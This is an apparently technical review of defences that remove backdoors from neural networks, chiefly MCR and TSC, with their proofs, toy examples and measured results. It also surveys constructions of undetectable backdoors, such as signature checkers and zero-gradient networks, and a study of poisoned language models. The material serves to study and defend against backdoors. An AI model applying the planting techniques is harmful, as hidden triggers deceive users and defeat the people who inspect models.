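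This bend fits the clean data, but training is not proven to find it. If the bend's incoming weights from $x_2$ were −1.5 instead of 0.5, every clean output on the curve would stay the same, since $x_2$ is always 0 in clean data. But at $t=0.5$, the triggered input (1, 1) would then give 0, and the backdoor would work again. Training that starts halfway between the ends avoids the bend with −1.5 only because those weights start at 0.5 and clean data never changes them.

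Gradient descent also might not find output weights of (3, 3). The output weights halfway along the line are negative, so the first updates reduce the clean loss partly by lowering the hidden weights from $x_1$. The units could then stop responding before their output weights become positive.

The example also suggests why MCR may work better with two separately trained models than with a model and its fine-tuned copy. Separate training runs usually place similar features in different neurons, much as the swap does. A defender with only one model can create a similar mismatch by reordering the neurons in a copy, which is how TSC starts.

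### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

TSC takes the backdoored model, a set of clean samples, a training method, a value of $t$, the number of epochs for each curve and the number of rounds. Peng and colleagues use $t=0.4$ and three rounds for classifiers. Each round has six steps and starts from the current model, which in the first round is the backdoored one.

1. **Unalign a copy.** The defender copies the current model and runs the clean samples through it. For each hidden layer, the Hungarian algorithm finds the order of neurons that correlates least with the original order. Reordering one layer doesn't change the activations of the next, so the defender can solve each layer separately.

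2. **Fit the first curve.** The current model is at one end and the unaligned copy at the other. The bend starts halfway between them and trains on the clean samples for 200 epochs.

3. **Take the network at $t=0.4$.** Its weights are 36% the current model, 48% the bend and 16% the unaligned copy. Peng and colleagues find that networks in this part of the curve have a high poisoned loss, which is what the defender wants, but also a higher clean loss than those from MCR.

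4. **Realign that network.** The defender aligns it with the current model, again using clean samples. Reordering alone leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the recovery has to come from the next step.

5. **Fit a second curve.** This one joins the current model to the realigned network, and trains for another 200 epochs on the same clean samples. The current model is accurate on clean data, so networks on this curve can recover some of the accuracy lost on the first one.

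6. **Take the network at $t=0.4$ on the second curve.** This becomes the current model for the next round.

Between rounds, the defender briefly fine-tunes the new model. Peng and colleagues describe this step in their text but omit it from their pseudocode, so anyone reimplementing the method from the pseudocode alone would skip it.

The original backdoored weights are an endpoint only in the first round. From the second round on, both curves start from the partly repaired model. None of the steps involves finding the trigger, guessing the target class or identifying which neurons belong to the backdoor. Unalignment moves the useful neurons along with the harmful ones, so training on clean samples then has to restore the useful behaviour.

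Peng and colleagues give two reasons to expect that the backdoor will not return. Both curves are trained only on clean samples, and the realignment also uses only clean samples, so it matches neurons by how they respond to ordinary images. They argue that this makes the second curve more likely to pass through a region that suits clean data than one that suits the poisoned data. They support the design with upper bounds on the loss, but these bounds do not guarantee that the backdoor disappears.

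### Why one round may not be enough

The second curve restores accuracy by moving towards a model that still has the backdoor, and it can also restore some of the backdoor. The two-neuron network shows this if we assume, for simplicity, that training on the first curve raises the bend's two output weights equally until the clean input (1, 0) gives an output of exactly 1 at $t=0.4$, that the second bend stays at its starting point, and that there is no fine-tuning between rounds.

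In the first round, unalignment swaps the two units. The trigger unit does not activate on clean data, so its correlation with the other unit is undefined, but the distance-based version of the formula still leads to the swap. At $t=0.4$ on the first curve, the triggered input (1, 1) gives 1.84, as in the table, and the backdoor is gone.

The first unit in this network has a weight of 0.6 on $x_1$, and the second has 0.4. The first unit is already the better match for the original network's first unit, so realignment keeps the units in the same order. With a straight line as the second curve, the result is a mixture of 60% the original network and 40% the repaired one. This mixture outputs 0.69 for the clean input (1, 0), which is still correct. It outputs −0.46 for the triggered input (1, 1), so the backdoor works again, although less strongly than at the start.

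Repeating the round raises the triggered output to 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. A third round raises it to 1.08, and the network then resists the trigger. The output for the clean input stays between 0.67 and 0.74 throughout. After the third round, even the triggered negative input (0, 1) gets the right answer, with an output of 0.34. The number of rounds needed depends on the starting weights.

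In real networks, Peng and colleagues found that one round was not enough to remove the SSBA backdoor from a CIFAR-10 classifier, and that the attack success rate along the second curve fell with each round. The number of rounds needed depended on the attack and the poisoning rate. With a poisoning rate of 10%, one or two rounds removed some backdoors, including the one from the white-square attack. At 1%, it took three rounds to remove all of them. The defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so it is safer to run all three rounds every time, although this reduces accuracy somewhat for models that needed fewer.

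### Where the labels come in

Only the loss computation in curve training depends on the type of model. The pseudocode for TSC takes the training method as an input, like the model or the value of $t$, so the defender can choose a method that suits the model.

To repair an ordinary classifier, the defender uses cross-entropy loss, which needs class labels. For a SimCLR encoder, the defender uses the contrastive loss, which needs no labels. For CLIP, the defender uses the loss that matches images with captions, which needs captions but no class labels.

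TSC therefore needs labels only if the chosen loss does. Reordering neurons and taking a network from a curve never require labels, and fine-tuning between rounds can use the same loss used to train the curves.

Like TSC, MCR can be trained without labels. Zhao and colleagues used cross-entropy in their experiments, but they define the path for any loss the user specifies. Peng and colleagues describe MCR as independent of the data format and also apply it to SimCLR and CLIP encoders. TSC adds the reordering and the second curve.

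A defender with no labels can run either method but can't check the result by measuring clean accuracy, as is usual, because that requires a task with known answers. The defender can instead track the contrastive loss, which shows whether the encoder still matches related items, but not how well a later classifier will work on its features.

### Default settings

Peng and colleagues use the following settings for TSC in their main experiments:

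| Setting | Classifiers | SimCLR encoders | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| $t$ on both curves | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Epochs per curve | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Clean data | 5% of the training set | 5% of the training set | All of MS-COCO |
| Supervision | Class labels | None beyond the images | Captions |

Increasing $t$ towards 0.5, or adding rounds, removes backdoors more reliably but lowers clean accuracy. Results on the first curve are roughly symmetric around $t=0.5$ because both ends compute the same function. The second curve connects the current model to the network from the first curve, and accuracy and attack success both tend to fall as $t$ moves away from the current model's end.

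The two curves could each have their own value of $t$, but Peng and colleagues use a single value to keep the method simple. They recommend staying between 0 and 0.5, where moving further along either curve has broadly the same effect. A separate value for the second curve might balance accuracy and backdoor removal better, since accuracy on that curve remains high even near $t=0.5$.

Encoders needed less intervention. In one test on a SimCLR encoder, one round at $t=0.2$ removed the backdoor. The researchers chose two rounds at $t=0.25$ to leave a margin for other attacks, and they recommend more rounds and a higher $t$ for cautious defenders.

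A defender can't tune these settings for a particular model, because that would require triggered inputs. Peng and colleagues had the triggers, and chose the classifier settings by averaging results over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison includes the same attacks, so good results there are partly due to this tuning. Results on other datasets with the same settings are better evidence of what a defender could expect.

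### Computing cost

The two curves account for most of the computation in TSC. With the default settings for classifiers, three rounds of two curves at 200 epochs each come to 1,200 epochs. Each epoch covers only 5% of the training set, so on CIFAR-10 the total is

$$3\times 2\times 200\times 0.05 = 60$$

epochs' worth of images from the full training set. The original training took 100 epochs. In terms of images processed, the repair handles 3 million and the original training 5 million. TSC therefore costs about 60% as much as training the classifier in the first place, before counting the fine-tuning between rounds. The original training on ImageNet100 took 200 epochs, so the same calculation gives 30%.

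Each training step takes slightly more computation than an ordinary one, because the defender must first combine three sets of weights to build the network at $t$. Storing the three sets also takes more memory. Alignment adds little computation in comparison, because it happens twice per round and involves running the clean samples through the networks without computing gradients.

MCR takes much less compute because it needs only one curve. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 100 epochs on 2,500 images meant processing 250,000 images, equivalent to five passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. Fine-tuning a copy for the single-model version added the equivalent of four more passes.

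TSC therefore mainly reduces the amount of clean data needed. Someone with all 50,000 clean images could train a new classifier without a backdoor, using less than twice the computation of the repair. This isn't realistic with 2,500 images. When Zhao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network from scratch on that many, it classified only 50% of test images correctly.

For large encoders, repair takes less computation relative to the original training. Two rounds on CLIP take 800 epochs on about 120,000 images, or about 96 million images counting repeats. This is a lot of computation for most users, but only about a quarter of one pass through the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used to train the model.

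## What the proofs guarantee from a few clean samples

Peng and colleagues support TSC with a theorem that gives upper bounds on the average loss along two Bézier curves that start at the same network. The theorem doesn't establish which curve has the higher loss, and the bounds don't depend on the number of clean samples. Other work does prove that a repair removes backdoors, but only for functions much simpler than an image classifier.

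### The theorem and its premises

Let $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\theta_C$ be the weights of three trained networks of the same design. One curve joins A to B and another joins A to C. The distance between the features of A and B in layer $l$, on a dataset $D$, is

$$M_l(\theta_A,\theta_B;D)=\sum_i\big\|x^{A}_{i,l}-x^{B}_{i,l}\big\|^2$$

where the $x$ are activations, as in the alignment formula. Peng and colleagues make five assumptions:

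- The activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, so a change in their input changes their output by at most a fixed multiple. For ReLU, the multiple is 1.
- In every layer, B's features are at least as close to A's as C's are: $M_l(\theta_A,\theta_B;D)\le M_l(\theta_A,\theta_C;D)$.
- Each layer of B has the same weight norm as the matching layer of C. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
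- The trained displacements of the two bends also have equal norms in each layer.
- All three networks are close to optimal on $D$, with outputs within some small $\epsilon$ of the correct ones.

If $\bar L_{AB}$ and $\bar L_{AC}$ are the average losses along the two curves, the theorem gives bounds $U_{AB}$ and $U_{AC}$ with

$$\bar L_{AB}\le U_{AB},\qquad \bar L_{AC}\le U_{AC},\qquad U_{AB}\le U_{AC}$$

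A corollary applies this to reordered neurons. Let $\hat B$ be network B after alignment with A, and $B'$ the same network after unalignment. Then

$$U_{A\hat B}\le U_{AB}\le U_{AB'}$$

Two of the premises now hold automatically. One holds because alignment and unalignment can both leave every neuron in place, so the closest ordering is at least as close as the current one, and the furthest is at least as far away. The other holds because reordering a layer's weights doesn't change their norm. The proof must still assume that the bends have equal norms. The earlier theorem by Tatro and colleagues gives only the left-hand inequality, but TSC's first curve depends on the right-hand one.

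The networks in the theorem are plain stacks of layers, but the ResNets in the experiments also have shortcut connections and normalisation. The proof measures loss by the distance between an output and a fixed correct output. SimCLR and CLIP are trained with contrastive losses, which have no fixed target, so the theorem fits them less well than it fits classifiers.

### The proof, layer by layer

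At position $t$ on the curve from A to B, the first layer has weights $(1-t)W_1^A+tW_1^B+2t(1-t)\tilde W_1$, where $\tilde W_1$ is the displacement of the bend in that layer. For an input $x_0$, the difference between this layer's output and that of the same layer in A has a norm of at most

$$t\,\big\|x^A_1-x^B_1\big\|+2t(1-t)\,\big\|\tilde W_1\big\|\,\|x_0\|$$

The first term comes from moving towards B, and the second comes from the bend. Replacing B with C cannot decrease the first term, and the second stays the same because the bends have equal norms. The bound is therefore at least as high on the curve to C.

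The activation function multiplies any difference by at most its Lipschitz constant, so the bounds stay in the same order at the next layer. The bound there is the earlier difference times the norms of the layer's weights, plus two new terms like those above. The same argument works for every layer. At the output, the endpoints' small errors add the same $\epsilon$ to both bounds, and multiplying the distance between outputs by the Lipschitz constant of the loss gives a bound on the loss.

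Peng and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one sample. The proof doesn't extend directly to several samples, because a smaller total distance doesn't imply a smaller distance for each sample. This gap looks repairable, since the average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance, and bounds that use this square root keep their order.

### Upper bounds and actual losses

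As stated, the theorem guarantees only that suitable bounds exist, which is true for any two curves with finite losses. The first curve's bound could be its actual loss, and the second's could be any number above both losses. The proof constructs specific bounds that are more informative, but even these don't determine which loss is higher. If the bounds are 1 and 3, the first curve's loss could be 0.9 and the second's 0.1.

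The bounds are also very loose for deep networks, because each layer multiplies the possible difference by the norm of its weights. With a common choice of starting weights, a layer connecting 512 neurons to 512 others has a norm of about 32, so ten such layers multiply the difference by $32^{10}$, or about $10^{15}$. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so a bound this large is not useful.

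The two-neuron network from the previous section is small enough for us to compare the bounds with the actual errors. At the midpoint of the curve to the swapped copy, with the bend's output weights at (3, 3), the proof's formula bounds the output error for the clean input (1, 0) at about 7.1. Of this, 2.2 comes from the different order of the neurons and the rest involves the bend. The actual error is zero. For the triggered input (1, 1), the backdoored network outputs −2 and the midpoint network outputs 2, so the difference is 4, which equals the bound. The bound is higher for the clean input, even though only the triggered output has changed.

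### The missing difference between clean and triggered data

The theorem applies to any dataset that meets its premises. These can be clean images or triggered images scored against the attacker's target, since a backdoored network is close to optimal on both. Unalignment therefore raises the bounds on both the clean loss and the poisoned loss, but a repair has to raise the poisoned loss while keeping the clean loss low.

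In TSC, this difference has to come from training the curve on clean samples only. The theorem doesn't model that training and makes assumptions only about the norms of the two trained bends. A bend that preserved the backdoor would also satisfy those assumptions if it had the right norm.

The training procedure does not make the norms equal. A bend between two nearly identical networks can stay close to the midpoint, while a bend between a network and its unaligned copy may have to move far from it to restore accuracy. In the two-neuron example, the displacement is zero on the curve to the fine-tuned copy and has a norm of about 5.7 on the curve to the swapped copy. This violates the equal-norm assumption, but the theorem's conclusion still holds because the larger displacement raises the bound that should be higher. If the displacement were larger on the other curve, the order of the bounds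 could reverse.

The defender also computes the new order of the neurons from clean images, but the claim needs to hold for triggered ones. An order that moves features far apart on clean images may not do so on triggered images. In the extreme case of the two-neuron network, both hidden units output 1 for the triggered input (1, 1), so swapping them does not change that input's features.

The corollary still holds for TSC's first curve despite this mismatch. The curve joins a network to a copy of itself, so before reordering the distance between their features is zero on any data, and no reordering can make it smaller. Because this is true even of a reordering that swaps just two neurons in a large network, the corollary gives no reason to expect the ordering chosen on clean images to work best against a trigger. A comparison with MCR would need further assumptions, because fine-tuning a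 copy changes its weight norms.

None of these results includes the number of clean samples. A theorem about sample size would have to show how well a curve trained on, say, 2,500 images performs on new images, and how the poisoned loss changes during training. In practice, the amount of clean data can matter a lot. In *TARE* (2026), the accuracy lost by fine-pruning one poisoned ResNet-18 ranged from zero to four percentage points when only the defender's share of clean data changed.

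### The reasoning behind the two curves

The abstract of the TSC paper describes a proof that the method "amplifies the loss on poisoned samples", but the body says, more accurately, that the upper bound on this loss increases. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that unalignment loosens the bound on the clean loss, and give this as their reason for adding a second curve.

The informal argument for the first curve is more persuasive than the corollary. Networks between two loss basins have to be trained before they work, and training on clean images does not reward restoring the response to the trigger. However, training can still restore the backdoor if the useful and harmful features share weights.

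The theory fits the second curve better, at least on clean data, because the realignment uses clean images and is meant to lower the loss on them. Setting aside the assumption about the bends, the corollary therefore gives a smaller upper bound on the loss for the aligned curve than for the unaligned one, although the actual loss may behave differently.

Peng and colleagues use a hypothetical network to argue that the poisoned loss stays high on the second curve. This network is aligned with the backdoored model and has the same layer norms as the network from the first curve, but the trigger works on it more often. They reason that its features on triggered images must therefore be closer to those of the backdoored model. The theorem's upper bound on poisoned loss would then be lower for a curve to this network than for TSC's actual second curve.

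Two networks can give similar outputs while having different features in their hidden layers, so similarity of features must be proved separately. The network from the first curve also violates the premise that all endpoints are close to optimal, because the defender chose it for its high poisoned loss. In the two-neuron example, the second curve brought the backdoor back after the first round.

No condition on the clean loss alone can close these gaps because, as the previous section showed, two bends can give identical outputs on every clean input while only one removes the backdoor. A guarantee needs further assumptions about how the network was trained, what the attacker can do, or what the correct labels look like.

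### Backdoors that survive inspection and fine-tuning

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classification of any input by altering it slightly.

One backdoor construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and controls the output when the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and backdoored networks differ, however many clean samples it uses. This guarantee assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard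 to reverse.

Someone who inspects the network may still notice the checker, and Peng and colleagues exclude extra malicious components from their threat model. But such components are not always clearly separate from ordinary weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe signature checkers that fit into a neural network of about four layers.

They also prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that computes the same function but has zero gradient for every possible loss. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. Gradient descent never changes it, so a defender cannot repair it this way, whatever data they use.

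This defeats the single-model version of MCR. Fine-tuning leaves the copy identical to the original, so both ends of the curve are the same point. The bend starts there too, and its gradient is zero, so MCR returns the backdoored network unchanged. Weight decay could still move the weights, though, and a defender would probably notice that training had no effect. The theorem doesn't determine the outcome for TSC, because the unaligned copy is at a different point and the networks between the two ends may have nonzero gradients.

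Another construction uses a network with one hidden layer of random weights, where training sets only the output weights. The attacker follows the client's algorithm exactly but tampers with the random numbers it uses. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a network trained without tampering, even given all the weights and the training data. The trigger is a secret vector added to the input, and it is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can reuse it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor can be made to survive fine-tuning.

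Researchers have since tried to extend the result to more realistic networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a pretrained model. Obfuscation, a cryptographic way of hiding how a program works, allows similar backdoors in arbitrary networks but is still impractical.

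*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a result for deep networks whose first layer is random and compresses the input. Statistical undetectability holds however much computing power the detector has. A full proof for modern networks trained in the usual way remains open, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) offers a proof in an idealised setting and experiments in which defences that work on the weights were ineffective.

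It may still be possible to remove a backdoor that can't be detected. But the defender can't tell which models need repair, so they have to apply the removal method to every model from an untrusted source.

### Smoothing the input

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't change the weights. For each input, the defender adds random noise several times, runs the model on the noisy versions, and averages the outputs. This takes a constant number of queries per input and no labels. If two inputs are much closer than a chosen distance $\sigma$, their averaged outputs are nearly the same, whatever the attacker has done to the model. A trigger that changes the input only slightly therefore can't change the output much.

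The averaged model stays accurate only if the correct answers vary smoothly between nearby inputs, and its accuracy falls as $\sigma$ increases. The defender also needs to know how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger trigger.

Smoothing also fails if the attacker targets a particular input instead of using a small trigger. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers for that input and all nearby inputs. Averaging then returns the corrupted answer, while accuracy over the whole population hardly changes.

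### Backdoors and ordinary features

Knowing what counts as a backdoor is a separate difficulty. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without information about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. If airplane photos from one source all had a white square in the corner, a network could learn the square as valid evidence for "airplane", but an attacker could produce exactly the same training set.

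This is a limit on finding poisoned examples in a training set, and collecting more examples from the same source doesn't remove it. Khaddaj and colleagues get around the limit by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They formalize this assumption and develop a way to detect the backdoor when it holds.

The clean samples used by MCR and TSC show what the network should do on ordinary inputs, but they can't show whether a feature missing from all of them is malicious or just rare. In the two-neuron network, the unit that detects $x_2$ could implement a backdoor or encode useful knowledge about an uncommon case, and clean samples with $x_2=0$ are consistent with both. A repair that removes whatever the samples don't support may also remove legitimate knowledge.

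### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor can be removed without first being detected when the correct labels have a known kind of structure. Their approach comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program for addition modulo $n$ gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, a user can pick a random $u$, ask the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, then ask it to add the results. All three questions involve random numbers, so at most about 45% of attempts contain an error. The majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right, even if the program is always wrong when asked for $x+y$ directly.

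A repair is secure if its output is nearly indistinguishable from a model drawn from a "canonical" distribution of clean models, whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. This distribution depends on the task but not on the suspect model, so the attacker's choices have almost no influence on the result.

The definition applies only if the suspect model is accurate on average and the correct labels belong to a suitable family. The defender can check the first condition with a modest number of labelled samples, but usually assumes the second. The proofs in the table below also require uniformly distributed inputs.

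| Correct labels are close to | Clean labelled samples | Queries to the suspect model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function of $n$ bits | $O\!\left(\frac{s+\log(1/\tau)}{\tau^2(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\right)$ | Polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$ | A complete new model |
| A linear function of $n$ numbers | 0 | $O(s)$ | One prediction, with error up to $20n$ times larger |
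| A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ numbers | 0 | $O(ds)$ | One prediction, with error up to $O(nd^2)^d$ times larger |

Here $s$ is a security parameter, and increasing it makes the chance of failure negligible. The suspect model has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_0$, and the new one at most $\varepsilon_1$.

The Fourier result relies on writing any function of $n$ bits, each 1 or −1, as a weighted sum of parities, which are products of subsets of the bits. It assumes the true function is $\tau$-heavy, meaning that every weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. It also requires the suspect model's mean squared error to be at most $(\tau/6)^2$, which puts each of the model's parity weights within $\tau/3$ of the corresponding weight in the true function. Parities with nonzero weight in the true function therefore have weights of size at least $2\tau/3$ in the suspect model, and the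 others have weights of size at most $\tau/3$.

This gap lets the defender identify the correct parities by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. The algorithm returns the same list for every sufficiently accurate model, with or without a backdoor. The defender then estimates the weights from clean labelled samples and discards the suspect model. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on $n$.

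The suspect model must be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, its error rate can be at most $(\tau/12)^2$. Since $\tau$ can't exceed 1 for such functions, the limit is never higher than about 0.7%. The paper's main practical example is a decision tree of depth $\log n$ on $n$ input bits, for which $\tau=2/n$. When $n=100$, the model can be wrong on only about one input in 360,000. The backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier was wrong on about 7% of clean images.

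The method for linear functions doesn't need labelled samples, except to check the model's accuracy. To predict the label of an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, uses the model to predict their labels, and extrapolates linearly to $x^*$. Each point, taken by itself, is uniformly distributed, and the model is accurate on most such points even if the attacker has corrupted every point near $x^*$. The defender repeats this and takes the median to remove the effect of occasional bad predictions. For polynomials of degree $d$, the defender uses $d+1$ points and fits a degree-$d$ polynomial to their predicted labels.

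Small errors at the random points can grow considerably at $x^*$, as the table shows. For linear labels with harmless random noise, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce the growth to about $n^{0.9}$ and prevent the attacker from biasing the average prediction. This version also needs some labelled samples.

All these methods query the model without looking at its weights. Like TSC, they don't try to find the trigger or decide whether there is one. But they are proven to remove the attacker's influence, which TSC is not, because they rebuild the answer from structure that the defender knows in advance. Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs have a comparable structure.

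### When removal is no easier than retraining

A repair method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model on clean data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that this is sometimes impossible. If the correct label of every input is an independent coin toss, any repair that uses $k$ clean samples and $q$ queries to the model can do no better than a learner that uses about $2(k+q)$ clean samples and no model.

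This result shows that a general guarantee must include an assumption about the task. Repairing image classifiers may still be possible, since real image labels are far from random. The result also covers only defenders who query the model. Access to the weights, which MCR and TSC require, might help.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, examines defenders who can read the whole model. The attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger but almost the same elsewhere. The defender can draw random inputs and label them with the function it is given, but has no labels from a trusted source.

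With unlimited computing power, whether a class of functions can be defended depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With limited computing power, any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The converse is false, and defending small decision trees is strictly easier than learning them. But Christiano and colleagues also use obfuscation to show that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient method can protect every function a network might compute, though one could still work on the networks that ordinary training produces.

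### Backdoors installed only through poisoned data

The impossibility results above assume a powerful attacker, for example one who can write the weights or control the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose trigger rule influences training only through the labels of poisoned data. The trigger rule determines which inputs activate the backdoor, and it can be as simple as "contains a white square" or much more complicated.

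Kaneko observes that if training on poisoned data installs the backdoor, the same training is an algorithm for learning the trigger rule. A defender who has as many examples as the attacker used, each labelled as triggered or not, can run the training again and recover the rule to the same accuracy. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. Hiding a secret key in the rule therefore doesn't help the attacker.

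Kaneko tested two trigger rules that depended on a secret key, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key was drawn so that recovering the rule was a hard cryptographic problem, both remained at chance.

The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It also covers only reconstruction of the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from removal. A defender using MCR or TSC couldn't apply the proof to their samples. Those samples are all clean, so a rule that treats no input as a trigger fits them perfectly.

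## Measurements of accuracy and attack success along the path

Unlike a defender, researchers who know the trigger can test the network at every position $t$ on a curve. Their measurements mostly fit Peng and colleagues' explanation for TSC, but other explanations predict similar results.

### Curves between two backdoored models

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy and attack success along curves connecting two VGG networks trained separately on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The two endpoint networks had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, and attack success rates of 99.93% and 98%. On a curve trained with 2,500 clean images, the network at $t=0.1$ had a clean accuracy of 88% and an attack success rate of 1.1%. The trigger had little effect on most networks between $t=0.1$ and $t=0.9$.

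The amount of clean data mainly affected accuracy. With 50 images instead of 2,500, accuracy at $t=0.1$ was only 63%, but the attack success rate was still 2.5%. Removing the backdoor probably doesn't cause this loss of accuracy, because it also appears on curves between networks that never had a backdoor. On those curves, training on 1,000 images reduced accuracy by up to 10%, and training on 2,500 by up to 5%.

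Zhao and colleagues also compared the predictions for triggered images with the correct classes. Away from the ends of the path, the error on triggered images followed a similar pattern to the error on clean images. This suggests that the networks recognised the object in a triggered image, rather than just assigning the image to a wrong class other than the attacker's.

These results fit the idea that differences in neuron order help. But the two networks were presumably also far apart in weight space, so the results don't show whether order or distance was responsible.

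### Curves between a model and its own copy

Peng and colleagues study one case in detail, a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by SSBA. Before any repair, its ACC was 93.27% and its ASR was 94.91%. They plot the clean loss and the poisoned loss around each curve. A quadratic Bézier curve lies in the plane through its two endpoints and the control point that bends it, so a two-dimensional plot can show the whole path.

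On the MCR curve to a fine-tuned copy, where the poisoned loss stays low throughout, MCR produced a network with an ASR of 92.06%.

On TSC's curve to the unaligned copy, the poisoned loss rises sharply towards the middle, and the clean loss rises too. Peng and colleagues had expected a high poisoned loss but a low clean loss. Because almost any damage to a network raises both losses, the losses along this curve alone can't show that the method acts on the backdoor in particular.

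The curve to the realigned network is better evidence. Along it, the poisoned loss rises gradually from the backdoored end, while the clean loss stays well below that of the network taken from the previous curve. The backdoor still survived the first round, because cross-entropy can increase a lot before the prediction changes. If a network gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.99, the poisoned loss is 0.01. At a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, about 50 times higher, but the network still predicts the attacker's class.

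The attack success rate (ASR) measurements are more informative than the loss maps. Between $t=0$ and $t=0.5$, accuracy and ASR both fall faster on the curve to the unaligned copy than on the mode connectivity repair (MCR) curve or the curve to the realigned network. The curve to the realigned network has a much lower ASR than the MCR curve. After three rounds, ASR was 2.18% and accuracy was 89.43%, down 3.84 percentage points.

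### Effects of $t$ and the number of rounds

In the tests that Peng and colleagues used to choose the classifier settings, accuracy stopped falling at $t=0.5$. It recovered between 0.5 and 0.95, but the backdoors became harder to remove again.

This reversal comes from how TSC uses $t$. At $t=0.95$, the unaligned copy makes up about 90% of the network taken from the first curve. Realigning that network nearly recovers the original backdoored model, so the second curve joins the model to a near-duplicate that still has the backdoor.

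A single round was not enough even with $t$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and three rounds gave more consistent results across attacks than one or two.

Lower poisoning rates also required more rounds on ImageNet100, even though a backdoor learned from fewer examples tends to be weaker. Before repair, SSBA had an ASR of 73.44% at a 1% poisoning rate, compared with 94.91% at 5%. MCR was also less effective against the white-square attack at lower poisoning rates, leaving an ASR of 2.01% at a 10% poisoning rate, 7.62% at 5%, and 18.06% at 1%.

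The theorem behind TSC doesn't include the poisoning rate, so it can't explain this. A backdoor learned from many poisoned images may interfere more with clean ones, so clean training would tend to change it. The unrepaired white-square model had an ACC of 91.63% at a 10% poisoning rate and 93.14% at 1%, which fits this idea. But the model at 10% was also trained on fewer correctly labelled images, which could account for some of the difference.

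### Random noise and input gradients

Zhao and colleagues offer two analyses to explain why MCR works. In one, they add random noise to the weights of a backdoored model to see whether a repaired network could turn up by chance. The noise in each weight has a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two end models at that weight. These are the average results when they added noise to each of the two ends:

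| Dataset and network | ACC of noisy models | ASR of noisy models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 21% and 24% | 97% and 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 12% and 10% | 95% and 97% |
| SVHN (house numbers), VGG | 22% and 16% | 79% and 62% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 13% and 11% | 51% and 42% |

The paper also examines the individual results for 1,000 noisy versions of one model and concludes that a good network is unlikely to be found by chance. This conclusion is convincing because the noise ruined clean accuracy in every case.

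Whether the backdoor survived the noise is less clear. A broken network that assigned every image to the attacker's class would have an ACC of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and an ASR of 100%, whether or not it still detected the trigger. The ResNet results are close to these values. The perturbed networks in Wu and Wang's work on ANP also tended to assign images to the attacker's class, although they chose the perturbations to do as much harm as possible. Counting how many untriggered images the noisy models assign to the attacker's class would settle the question.

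The other analysis uses input gradients, which describe how a network's loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. For each image, Zhao and colleagues compute

$$m=\frac{|s-1|}{2}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the input gradient of a network on the curve and that of an end model. If the gradients point in the same direction, $m$ is 0, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 1. The networks on the curve resembled the end models more closely on clean images than on triggered ones. Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason why the path keeps clean accuracy while weakening the backdoor.

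This seems to describe the repair more than explain it. A network that has stopped responding to the trigger will usually have different gradients on triggered images, whatever made it stop. The argument also assumes that the loss on each image stays constant along the curve, but a successful repair changes the loss on triggered images scored against the attacker's class.

### Networks that rely on different cues

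*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* examines whether low-loss paths can join networks that base their predictions on different features. The researchers added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class. They trained one ResNet-18 on images with boxes and another on images without them. The box is easier to learn than an object's shape, so the network trained with boxes relied on it. They then tested the networks on images with the box in its usual place, with no box, with the box in a random place, and with the box kept but the picture behind it replaced.

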